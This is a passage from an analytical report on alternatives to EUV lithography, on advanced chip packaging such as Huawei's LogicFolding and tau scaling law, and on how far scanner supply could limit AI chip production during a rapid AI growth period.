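The American company Multibeam sells direct writers today, but not as a substitute for EUV. According to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, its new MBX system has some 18 miniature columns, each with one beam, that write in parallel with a resolution of 30 nm or finer. Multibeam claims ten times the productivity of a single-beam machine. In *MBX-300*, Multibeam promises "production-relevant throughput levels" but gives no figure in wafers per hour. If each column carried 0.2 microamperes, 18 of them would take about 1.6 hours to expose a whole wafer at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre.

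Multibeam's president, Ken MacWilliams, told LaPedus that the company's target markets do not need EUV. They include photonic chips, quantum computing, advanced packaging and circuits that give each chip its own secure identity. Direct writing suits these identity circuits because the machine can draw a different pattern on every chip, whereas a mask repeats the same one.

Orders for the machines are still small. Multibeam has shipped a system to the American contract chipmaker SkyWater. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for delivery in 2027, and Multibeam (2026) says the university will use it for research and for joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers.

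Direct writing could also cut the lines that spacer patterning produces. The cuts cover little of the wafer, so they need little charge. If they covered 5% of the surface, a beam that skipped the rest would take a twentieth of the time needed to expose the whole wafer. An earlier Multibeam design for this job placed 88 columns over one wafer and aimed for about five wafers per hour, roughly 2% of an EUV scanner's rated speed.

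Zhejiang University developed Xizhi, China's best-known direct writer. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) reports a precision of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm. In August 2025 the machine was in application testing, and Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon and several research institutes were discussing purchases. Export controls had kept Chinese laboratories from buying comparable foreign machines, such as Raith's 100-kilovolt writer. LaPedus reports that Raith's machine can resolve features below 5 nm.

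Xizhi also runs at 100 kilovolts and writes with a single beam. Even with a beam current of 0.2 microamperes, which is probably too high for lines this fine, it would need more than five weeks to expose a whole wafer with 8 nm features at 5% variation. CSIS considers it a real gain for Chinese research but expects limited commercial benefit, since the machine suits prototypes and masks rather than volume production.

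Direct writing suits prototypes because they need few wafers. If a set of immersion masks costs $5 million, the masks for a ten-wafer trial run cost $500,000 per wafer. A direct writer avoids that cost and lets engineers change the design between wafers.

### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants to replace ASML's scanner and compete with TSMC. (It is not the publication The Substrate, which worked on the forecast of China's lithography.) It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, and has built its own exposure tool. Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100M to take on ASML and TSMC* notes that the company is very secretive about how the tool works.

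*How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) examines the images that Substrate has released. One shows lines 12 nm wide with gaps of 24 nm, a pitch of 36 nm. Ordinary EUV can print lines at a pitch of about 28 nm in one exposure, so this is no advance in density. But the ends of the lines are only 13 nm apart, and a second image shows irregularly placed vias 12 nm across, some just 30 nm from centre to centre. Patel and colleagues put these results in the same class as high-NA EUV.

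Substrate claims an overlay of 1.6 nm or better. Patel and colleagues would want 1.0 to 1.2 nm for features of this size. They also do not know whether Substrate's figure applies between different machines, as ASML's 0.9 nm does. Substrate also claims that average line width varies by 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for ASML's scanner. Chipmakers' instruments usually cannot measure a variation that small, so outsiders would have trouble confirming the claim.

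Substrate promises to halve the cost of leading-edge wafers. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated a saving of 25% for a 5 nm-class process, using the most favourable assumptions. They also estimated that Substrate's tool would cost about $40 million, roughly a tenth of the price of a high-NA scanner. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, though the analysts who wrote the technical assessment had no access to the company's confidential information. They report that outside contacts also believe the tool is genuine, and that Substrate has exposed wafers with it through US national laboratories.

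Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. But DUV kept improving, so the industry had no need to solve the problems of X-rays. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography* finds that the approach Substrate describes is very similar to IBM's.

X-ray lithography still has its old problems. X-rays are even harder to focus than EUV light. At a wavelength of 6.5 nm, a dose contains only half as many photons as the same dose of EUV light, so random variation is worse. The photons also knock electrons loose in the resist, and these electrons blur the pattern as they travel. Some X-rays pass through the resist and can damage the transistors underneath.

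Substrate plans to run the machines in its own factories instead of selling them. Even if it succeeded, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would still depend on ASML, and new capacity would arrive only as fast as Substrate could build factories and develop all the other steps of a modern process. Patel and colleagues estimate that Substrate could reach volume production at the end of the decade in the very best case, after about two years to mature the process, one to design chips and one to increase output. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) considers the company unlikely to succeed. A rival, Inversion Semiconductor, is also working on accelerator-driven X-ray lithography, according to Li's *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (2026).

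### xLight's light source for ASML scanners

xLight, another Californian start-up, would replace only the light source. It is developing a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets that make them wiggle and emit intense light. Tsinghua University's accelerator source also uses electrons and magnets, but keeps the electrons circulating in a ring. xLight (2026) says one laser outside the factory could supply up to 16 scanners. Those scanners would be ASML's, so xLight could raise their output but would not end the dependence on ASML.

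xLight has public funding but has not finished its laser. In June 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a final award of $150 million to build and demonstrate a prototype in Albany, New York. That month the company, chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, was trying to raise another $350 million, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). Patel and colleagues noted in late 2025 that xLight had not yet exposed a wafer.

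The formula for an EUV scanner's throughput shows how much a stronger source could increase it. The table uses the stage speed and mirrors of ASML's NXE:3400C. Newer stages are faster and would raise all the figures.

| EUV power entering each scanner | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 211 | 150 |
| 1,000 W | 251 | 195 |
| 2,000 W | 294 | 251 |
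| Unlimited | about 350 | about 350 |

At today's doses, going from 1,000 to 2,000 W raises throughput by only 17%, because the scanner spends most of its time moving the wafer. At twice the dose the gain is 29%, so xLight's laser would help more if finer features forced chipmakers to use higher doses. Patel and colleagues expect mirror heating to become a limit as well. Supplying 16 scanners with 2,000 W each would take 32 kW of EUV light, before any losses between the laser and the scanners.

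xLight needs ASML's cooperation to connect its laser to the scanners. Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, reported in August that the company hoped for an agreement. ASML has its own plans for stronger sources. In September it rebuffed accelerator technology backed by Elon Musk and kept to its 1,000 W tin-plasma source, as Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reported. If ASML reaches 1,000 W in production by 2030, as it plans, xLight will have to offer much more power or a much lower cost to justify rebuilding a factory's light supply.

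### Lace Lithography's atom beams

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company that grew out of research at the University of Bergen, proposes to replace the scanner's light with helium atoms. RadioLocman's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* describes the EU-funded project behind it. The atoms are metastable, which means they hold extra energy until they strike a surface, where it can alter the resist. They pass through a mask with tiny openings, and their weak attraction to the edges of the openings narrows the beam further.

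Helium atoms have no electric charge, so they do not repel one another as electrons do, and their wavelength is so short that diffraction matters much less than with light. The project aims for features of 2 nm. Cherney and Nellis of Reuters report that Lace expects to make features a tenth the size of those possible now.

Random variation would still limit Lace's speed. If a feature 2 nm across needed 4,000 atoms to keep the dose as even as in Mapper's design, each square nanometre would have to receive 1,000 atoms, about 500 times the number of electrons Mapper planned to use. Lace would need a very intense beam to deliver that many atoms to a whole wafer in a minute or less.

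Lace raised $40 million in March 2026 from a group led by the venture firm Atomico that included Microsoft's venture fund, according to The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026). That brought its total funding to over $60 million, and Lace aims to have a pilot facility ready by 2029, according to Evertiq's *Atomico investerar i Lace Lithography* (2026).

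Lace still has to turn its experiments into an industrial machine. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists the technology as a proof of concept, which the project was to develop into a prototype and test with imec, and gives 2031 as the target for bringing it to market. *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026) also places commercial use in the next decade. Lace's machine would replace ASML's scanner if it succeeded, but on the company's own schedule it would arrive too late to relieve a shortage this decade.

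### Directed self-assembly

Directed self-assembly uses chemistry to refine a pattern that a scanner has already printed. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a block copolymer, whose molecules are two different chains joined end to end. The two kinds of chain repel each other but cannot separate completely, so heating the film makes them arrange themselves into fine stripes or dots. The printed pattern determines where the stripes run. The chipmaker then removes one kind of chain and uses the other as a stencil.

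The length of the molecules sets the spacing of the stripes, so the stripes can be more regular than the printed guide, or several can fit between two guide lines. But the method cannot produce an arbitrary circuit. As with spacer patterning, the chipmaker still has to print the guide and cut the lines. A stripe that joins the wrong neighbour can ruin a chip.

Self-assembly will probably be used to aid EUV. Patel and colleagues expect Intel to combine it with single high-NA exposures at its planned 14A process, where the finest metal pitch would be no tighter than 26 nm. They think this would make high-NA more cost-effective. For example, if self-assembly smooths rough lines, the scanner can use a lower dose and work faster. Chipmakers would still need to buy ASML's scanners, but would get more out of each one.

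### What an image of fine lines leaves unproved

Most of the evidence for the newer machines is small images of a single layer. These images establish resolution, at least over the area pictured, but can't be used to measure overlay. Measuring overlay requires engineers to print a second layer on top of the first, across whole wafers and preferably on a different machine.

A clean image is also very weak evidence about defects. Logic chips can tolerate about 0.01 defects per square centimetre in a layer. To show with 95% confidence that a process meets this limit, engineers would have to inspect about 300 square centimetres, over 40% of a wafer, without finding a defect. Mapper's published test images each covered one square micrometre, so it would take 30 billion of them, all flawless, to cover that area.

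Small samples can also hide a speed problem, so a useful throughput figure has to come from full wafers. At the direct-writing dose in the table, a 1-microampere beam draws a square millimetre of 13 nm features in under four seconds but takes almost three days to draw a whole wafer.

Uptime takes the longest to prove, because parts have to wear out before engineers learn how long they last. xLight needs especially high uptime, since a fault in its laser would stop every scanner connected to it. If the laser were available 84% of the time, as ASML's high-NA fleet was in July 2026, all 16 scanners would be idle for nearly four hours a day, in addition to their own downtime.

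## Getting more computing from coarser chips by packaging and stacking

Advanced packaging joins several dies, side by side or in stacks, so that they work as one chip. It can improve yield, shorten wires and let chipmakers reserve the finest process for the circuits that need it most. But they still have to print every die, so packaging adds computing only if there are enough wafers.

### Three ways to join dies

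The first method places dies side by side on an interposer, which wires them together. A scanner's exposure field limits a single die to about 850 mm², so larger processors must combine several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, join two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The second method stacks memory. In HBM, tiny solder bumps connect the vertical wires of one thinned DRAM die to those of the next. According to Epoch AI, memory makers plan stacks of 20 layers.

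The third method, hybrid bonding, presses two dies together so that copper pads on their faces fuse without solder. The pads can be much smaller and closer together than solder bumps. AMD already uses stacking to add cache (fast on-chip memory) above or below a processor, and its MI350X accelerator stacks compute dies on top of dies that handle cache and connections. Huawei goes further and splits individual circuit blocks between two dies.

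All three methods need much coarser lithography than the chips themselves, because dies exchange far fewer signals than they handle internally. A processor has billions of transistors, but Huawei's first stacked phone chip has only about 50 million connections between its dies. These connections are 1.5 micrometres (µm) apart, 46 times the pitch of the finest wires SMIC makes. Huawei aligns the dies to within 0.5 µm, while an immersion scanner has to align layers to within about 2.5 nm.

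The wiring in the package is just as coarse. Nikon sells a packaging machine that prints 1 µm-wide lines without a mask on 50 rectangular panels per hour (Nikon, 2026). A version for 1.5 µm lines, due in its 2027 fiscal year, should process at least 65 per hour.

### Why four small dies beat one large one

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the random-defect model gives a yield of 20% for a die of 8 square centimetres but 67% for one of 2 square centimetres.

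The gain depends on testing the small dies before assembly. Four neighbouring small dies are all good only 20% of the time, exactly as often as one large die. But the chipmaker can discard the bad ones and combine good dies from different parts of the wafer:

| | One die of 8 cm² | Four dies of 2 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 240 |
| Yield | 20% | 67% |
| Good dies | 12 | 161 |
| Complete processors before packaging losses | 12 | 40 |

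Packaging losses reduce this advantage. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's Ascend 910C packages work, and that rate would cut the 40 processors to 32. The small dies also need extra circuits to communicate with one another. If these add 10% to each die's area, the number falls to about 28, still more than twice as many as with large dies. The real gain is probably smaller, because large AI dies with spare blocks would have higher yields than in the simple model.

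A chipmaker with a poor process gains most from splitting a large die into smaller ones. At a low defect density of 0.05 per square centimetre, the large die yields 67% and the small one 90%, so splitting raises output by only 35% before packaging losses.

### Keeping EUV for the circuits that need it

Packaging also lets a designer make different parts of a processor on different processes. Cache and the circuits that communicate with other chips are good candidates for a coarser process, because they shrink less than logic. Ahmad and Wagner report that memory cells have barely shrunk in TSMC's latest processes.

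Suppose cache and communication circuits take up a third of an accelerator die made with EUV. Moving them to a separate die made with DUV can let each EUV wafer supply 50% more accelerators. The chipmaker needs additional DUV wafers and packaging, but no more EUV scanners. Nvidia's Rubin already puts some communication circuits on separate dies, though these do not necessarily use an older process.

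### Huawei's tau scaling law

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed a "tau scaling law" at a conference in Shanghai. Tau (τ) is the time needed to move or process data. Her paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), argues that the industry should measure progress by reductions in this time instead of by smaller transistors. It defines a tau for transistors, circuits, chips and whole systems, and expresses progress from one generation to the next as

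new τ = old τ / α

The paper puts the factor α at about 1.3 per year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems, based on Huawei's production experience. These values are what Huawei has achieved or hopes to achieve, and no physical principle in the formula guarantees that they will continue.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, finds "little new here". Ahmad and Wagner point out that other companies already use the same approach and call it system-technology co-optimisation. Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC China gives Huawei more credit, saying it seems to be the first company to turn these trends into a coherent theory (Fortune, *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC*, 2026).

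### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding is Huawei's main way of reducing tau within a chip. A chip's clock can run only as fast as its slowest path allows. A path is the chain of logic gates and wires that a signal must cross between two storage circuits in one clock cycle. Long wires slow the signal and use energy, and the amplifying circuits, called buffers, that designers add along them take up space and use more power. LogicFolding splits the gates of such a path between two dies that face each other, so a short vertical connection replaces a long horizontal wire.

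This only works if the vertical connections are about as dense as the chip's top wiring, which has a pitch of roughly 720 nm. Otherwise signals must travel sideways to reach a free connection. He Tingbo's paper recommends a bonding pitch less than three times that of the wiring, and ideally equal to it. The number of connections is roughly the die's area divided by the square of the bonding pitch. Applied to the 121 mm² dies of Huawei's first folded chip, this rule closely matches the figures in TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026):

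| Stage | Bonding pitch | Connections reported | Area / pitch² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 phone chip | 1.5 µm | about 50 million | 54 million |
| 2027 test chip | 1.0 µm | over 100 million | 121 million |
| Planned within three years | 0.72 µm | over 200 million | 233 million |

Only 10 to 15% of the connections in the 2026 chip carry signals.

### Why density per package misleads

Huawei (2026) expects its chips to reach a transistor density "equivalent to" a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but Bloomberg's report, carried by Fortune, described this as a plan to make 1.4 nm chips. Huawei calculates the density by dividing the number of transistors in all the stacked layers by the area of one layer. The transistors themselves would still be made with a much coarser process.

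Huawei also uses a formula that gives higher densities than Ahmad and Wagner's. The formula counts two transistors for every rectangle one gate pitch wide and one logic cell high. For SMIC's N+3 process, that gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 million per square millimetre, close to Huawei's published 155 million. The table shows Huawei's roadmap by both methods, in millions of transistors per square millimetre of package area.

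| Chip | Huawei's method | Ahmad and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026, two layers | 238 | about 175 |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, 2026, two layers | not given | 460 |

(The figure of 175 assumes the same ratio between the methods as in the other rows.)

The AMD accelerator stacks a die made on TSMC's 2 nm process on one made at 3 nm. Its theoretical density in 2026, counted the same way, is more than 50% above Huawei's target for 2031. Companies with EUV can stack dies too, so stacking doesn't remove their advantage. Ahmad and Wagner think Huawei's jump in 2031 would require a third layer, some use of EUV or much more aggressive DUV patterning.

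For the supply of computing, transistor density per area of silicon matters more than density per area of the stacked chip. By Huawei's count, the Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimetre over two layers, or 119 million per layer, which is 23% less than in the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. The new chip uses two dies of 121 mm² each, according to IT之家, while Ahmad and Wagner put its predecessor at about 140 mm². Huawei therefore needs about 70% more silicon for each phone processor.

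### The first folded chip

In September 2026, Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which its papers call Kirin 2026. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes what the technology channel Geekerwan found when a laboratory cut one open. The upper die contains most of the computing circuits, and the lower one holds cache and connections to the outside. Each major block spans both dies, so a processor core sits directly above its own cache. About 80,000 vertical wires carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

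*Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. The first product is therefore closer to AMD's stacked cache than to two full layers of logic, though its connections are much denser. He Tingbo's paper calls the design deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths.

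Huawei reports that typical wires in a core became 20% shorter and some critical paths 70% shorter. At the same performance, a fast processor core uses 41% less power. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. The core could run at the lower voltage because signals had less distance to cover in each clock cycle. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so the voltage drop alone would save about 33%. Shorter wires and fewer buffers could account for most of the remaining saving.

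The neural processing unit, which runs AI models on the phone, used 66% less power. But this saving probably comes mainly from using more circuits at a lower speed and voltage, which a designer could also do on a larger flat chip. The unit performs the same number of operations per second at a 63% lower clock speed, so it must do 2.7 times as much work in each cycle. Huawei also reports that power per unit of area fell by 73%, which implies a footprint about 26% larger and, over two layers, up to 2.5 times as much silicon.

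These are Huawei's own measurements. Bernstein analysts, quoted by IT之家, think the chip has narrowed the gap with Apple from about four years to three, but they still see yield and heat as problems for mass production. In the main Mate 90 phone range, Huawei uses the folded chip only in the most expensive models (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones with flagship Tau chips*). That could reflect low yield or high cost, but phone makers often reserve their best processor for such models.

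Huawei does not plan to fold an AI accelerator until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process. Before the Ascend 990, Huawei intends to improve its accelerators mainly by putting more silicon in each package. It plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while Epoch AI expects the process to become only about 20% denser. If design and clock speed stayed the same, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950.

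### Large clusters of weaker chips

Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The performance and power figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Blackwell NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
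| 16-bit petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) | about 300 | about 180 | 1.7 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Data each chip can send to the others per second | 0.4 terabytes | 0.9 terabytes | 0.4 |

Huawei's system is faster in total but uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, which a country with ample power can accept. The bigger drawback is that Huawei needs more than three times as many chips as Nvidia for the same performance.

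The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s and is due in late 2026. Each chip delivers 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, so a full system would reach about 16,400 petaflops, about as much as 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 17 racks. If Huawei put all of the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 into such systems, it could build about 130.

The chips in Huawei's SuperPoD cannot all exchange data with one another at full bandwidth, as those in Nvidia's rack can. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Each chip can send one terabyte per second into this network, but distant chips communicate over shared connections, and Huawei has not published how much data these can carry.

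The design suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised parts, or experts. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory and each chip less work, and most of the messages between chips are tiny. With other workloads, the chips could spend much of their time waiting for data. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

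### Heat, bonding yield and alignment

Phones are an easy place to start stacking logic because their processors draw little power for their area. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.08 watts per square millimetre of the Kirin's footprint, compared with roughly 0.6 watts per square millimetre for Nvidia's B200, including the power for its memory. Adding a second layer at the same power would double the B200's figure, and heat from one layer would have to pass through the other. He Tingbo calls tau "a time-scaling law, not an energy-scaling law", according to Newsgd. If designers use the time saved to raise clock speeds, the chip can run hotter than before.

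Bonding can also undo the yield advantage of small dies. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers before the chipmaker cuts them up, so a good die can be attached to a bad one. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, only 49% of the bonded pairs will. For dies of 800 mm² at the same defect density, Epoch AI calculates a yield of 12% per die and about 1% per pair, not counting bonding failures.

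Die-to-wafer bonding avoids most of this loss, because the chipmaker can test the dies first and join only good ones. In the 12% case, that could raise the number of working stacks about eightfold. But a machine must place each die separately, and sources disagree on whether China can buy such machines. TechSoda quotes a Taiwanese professor who says strict export controls cover them, which is why Huawei chose wafer-to-wafer bonding. Epoch AI lists both types of bonding machine as uncontrolled.

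Bonding can also distort the wafers, so later exposures may land in the wrong place. Nikon (2026) plans to release a machine in January 2027 that measures this distortion across the whole wafer and sends corrections to the scanner. TrendForce reports that Huawei expects to need three to five more years of work on problems such as wafer warping, alignment and design software.

### Memory supply and packaging capacity

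Stacking more logic does not help if memory can't supply it with data fast enough. On a conventional package, data enters through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so computing power grows faster than the space for memory connections. A second layer of logic makes the mismatch worse. In the long term, Huawei plans to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that connections can cover the whole surface.

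HBM is already scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. It cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. For now, Huawei fits one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, which moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the HBM version.

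Larger packages also use up packaging capacity faster. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the scanner's exposure field in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 15 interposers of the 2026 size but only five of the 2028 size. Fewer fit in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer, which is one reason manufacturers are turning to rectangular panels.

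China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades, and the flash maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in volume. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer bonders, received a record €250 million of orders in the last quarter of 2025, when China accounted for 45% of its sales. Chinese toolmakers are also developing bonders, and Naura showed one in March 2026. Some of the machines that deposit the metal for the vertical wires remain under export control, which could make stacks of three or more layers harder to build.

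## How firm the tool limit would be in a takeoff

A substitute can matter in a takeoff even if it only partly replaces EUV. If a chipmaker can cut the EUV time each wafer needs by a quarter, the same scanners can process a third more wafers. So how firm the tool limit is depends on how quickly the industry could find such savings and how long the takeoff lasts.

### Why EUV could become the tightest limit

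AI companies have run short of advanced packaging, then of electricity and data centres, and now of chips, according to Patel. Suppliers eased the earlier shortages fairly quickly, and Amazon has built a data centre in as little as eight months, but chip supply takes longer to expand. In 2026 and 2027 the main obstacle is a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the tools, because memory makers stopped building factories when prices were low. Patel expects EUV scanners to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029, after new factories open.

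A rough calculation gives similar timing. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. If their use doubles every year while total wafer output grows by 25% a year, the same rate as the EUV fleet, their share would multiply by 1.6 each year. It would reach about 49% in 2028 and 79% in 2029, and would pass 100% in 2030. Until then, AI chip production can grow faster than the scanner fleet by displacing other products.

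That displacement, together with better chips, helps explain the growth Epoch AI reports in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures the world's AI computing by the power it draws. It expects annual growth to fall from 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of EUV. The total would then be about 370 gigawatts.

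But the same forecast estimates that 700 EUV scanners could support 780 to 870 gigawatts of chips made from 2026 onwards. Half of their time would support 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than its projections require, so memory or packaging could still be the real limit. The forecast also takes its number of scanners from Patel, so it doesn't independently support his argument.

Critics of the cap reply that shortages lead people to find substitutes. When data centres could not get enough grid power, developers installed gas turbines on site. Patel's interviewer asked why chipmakers could not do something similar by returning to 7 nm. Patel thought this unlikely on a large scale, but conceded that buyers might become desperate enough to accept the higher cost and power use.

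### Taking capacity from phones, PCs and older products

The fastest way to get more AI chips is to use factories that now make chips for other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes advanced logic as less of a constraint than memory or packaging in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. Patel argues that no such capacity is left to win, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix.

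The two accounts describe different periods. Epoch AI's figures end in 2025, when most AI chips used processes in the 5 nm family. Nvidia has since moved to 3 nm, and Patel's interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis projection that Nvidia will have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity in 2027. Apple still has most of TSMC's 2 nm wafers in 2026. AI companies cannot quickly take over those wafers, because designing a chip for a new process takes more than a year.

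Epoch AI puts the supply of advanced wafers in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million. If all of them had gone to AI and could make Rubin chips, they would have been enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts, at Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt. But the same four designers already used over 90% of the HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, so extra logic dies would have had to wait for more of both.

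Memory supply is already shifting from phones to AI. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, because more expensive memory will raise phone prices. A wafer of HBM, the memory used for AI, holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The shift doesn't raise Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, which already assumes that AI gets every EUV scanner.

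Older factories could raise the ceiling. Patel's interviewer guessed that the world has about 150,000 wafers a month of 7 nm capacity. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all of it would make about 33 gigawatts of accelerators a year. A new 7 nm design might deliver at most a little over half the computing of Nvidia's B200 from the same silicon and power, so these chips would match less than 20 gigawatts of B200s, and even less of Rubin. The new chips would also need memory, and the makers of network chips and other 7 nm products would lose their supply.

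### Moving some layers from EUV to DUV

Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and the chipmaker moves n of them to DUV multipatterning. The same EUV fleet can then process 20 / (20 − n) times as many wafers. The table also shows the number of good chips relative to moving no layers, if each moved layer spoils an additional 1%, 3% or 5% of the chips.

| Exposures moved | Wafers | Good chips at 1% loss | At 3% loss | At 5% loss |
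|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.47 | 1.20 |

If five exposures move from EUV to DUV, the gain disappears once each moved layer spoils more than 5.6% of the dies. The chipmaker would also pay to process a third more wafers but get less than a third more working chips. It would therefore start with the layers that DUV handles best, such as straight wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, and keep EUV for dense holes and cuts.

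TSMC has already achieved a saving of this size by changing its design. If analysts' counts are right, cutting EUV exposures from about 25 in N3B to 19 in N3E let the same scanners make about 32% more wafers, and TSMC did not have to replace all the removed exposures with DUV.

Multipatterning would need many more immersion scanners. If a fleet of 350 EUV scanners, roughly the number expected by the end of 2026, worked only on wafers with 20 EUV exposures, making a third more wafers would take about 117 more EUV scanners, which is more than ASML can build in 2027. Doing that extra work with multipatterning, at two or three immersion exposures for each EUV exposure, would take about 155 to 235 immersion scanners at rated speeds. The additional wafers would also have about 50 ordinary DUV layers each, which would take about 190 more DUV scanners, though the industry would need those for any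 expansion.

*Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter from Capital Regime Intelligence, reports that the 30% capacity increase planned for 2027 covers immersion scanners as well as EUV. That would add about 40 immersion scanners a year to ASML's usual 130. Chipmakers already need those 130 for other layers, so moving a quarter of the exposures across the whole fleet would take several years.

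Multipatterning would also require more deposition, etching and measuring tools, and space to put them in, which makes it a poor remedy while clean rooms are scarce. In mid-2026 the TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar, quoted by LaPedus, did not expect TSMC to raise its spending on tools that year because it lacked both clean-room space for 3 nm and available tools. Each wafer would also spend longer in the factory. Moving five layers to multipatterning would add five to ten exposures, or about one to two weeks at the average time per layer.

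Memory makers could save EUV time more easily. If all the DRAM in Patel's gigawatt had a single EUV layer, as Micron's newest does, the gigawatt would need about 1.4 million EUV passes instead of 2 million, and the same fleet of scanners could support about 45% more gigawatts. ASML could then send logic factories the new scanners that memory makers no longer needed. Memory makers would again need extra steps and floor space, and they are already short of clean rooms.

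### The routes compared

Most entries in this table are rough estimates, counted from the end of 2026. They assume that memory and packaging keep up.

| Route | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Penalty per unit of computing | Needed from ASML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More EUV scanners | Fleet grows by about a quarter | Fleet roughly doubles | Fleet several times larger | None | EUV and DUV scanners |
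| Phone and PC capacity | Large for logic | Most of the rest | Little left to take | None for AI, but dearer phones and PCs | Nothing new |
| Existing 7 nm lines | Almost none, as AI chips need new designs | Under 20 GW a year in B200 terms | No more than that | About twice the power and silicon | Servicing |
| DUV for some EUV layers | Almost none | Up to a third more logic wafers | Less as pitches shrink | Lower yield, one to two weeks' delay | 1.3 to 2 immersion scanners per EUV scanner saved |
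| Cache and links on DUV dies | Little | Up to 50% more accelerators per EUV wafer | Similar | Extra packaging and silicon | DUV scanners |
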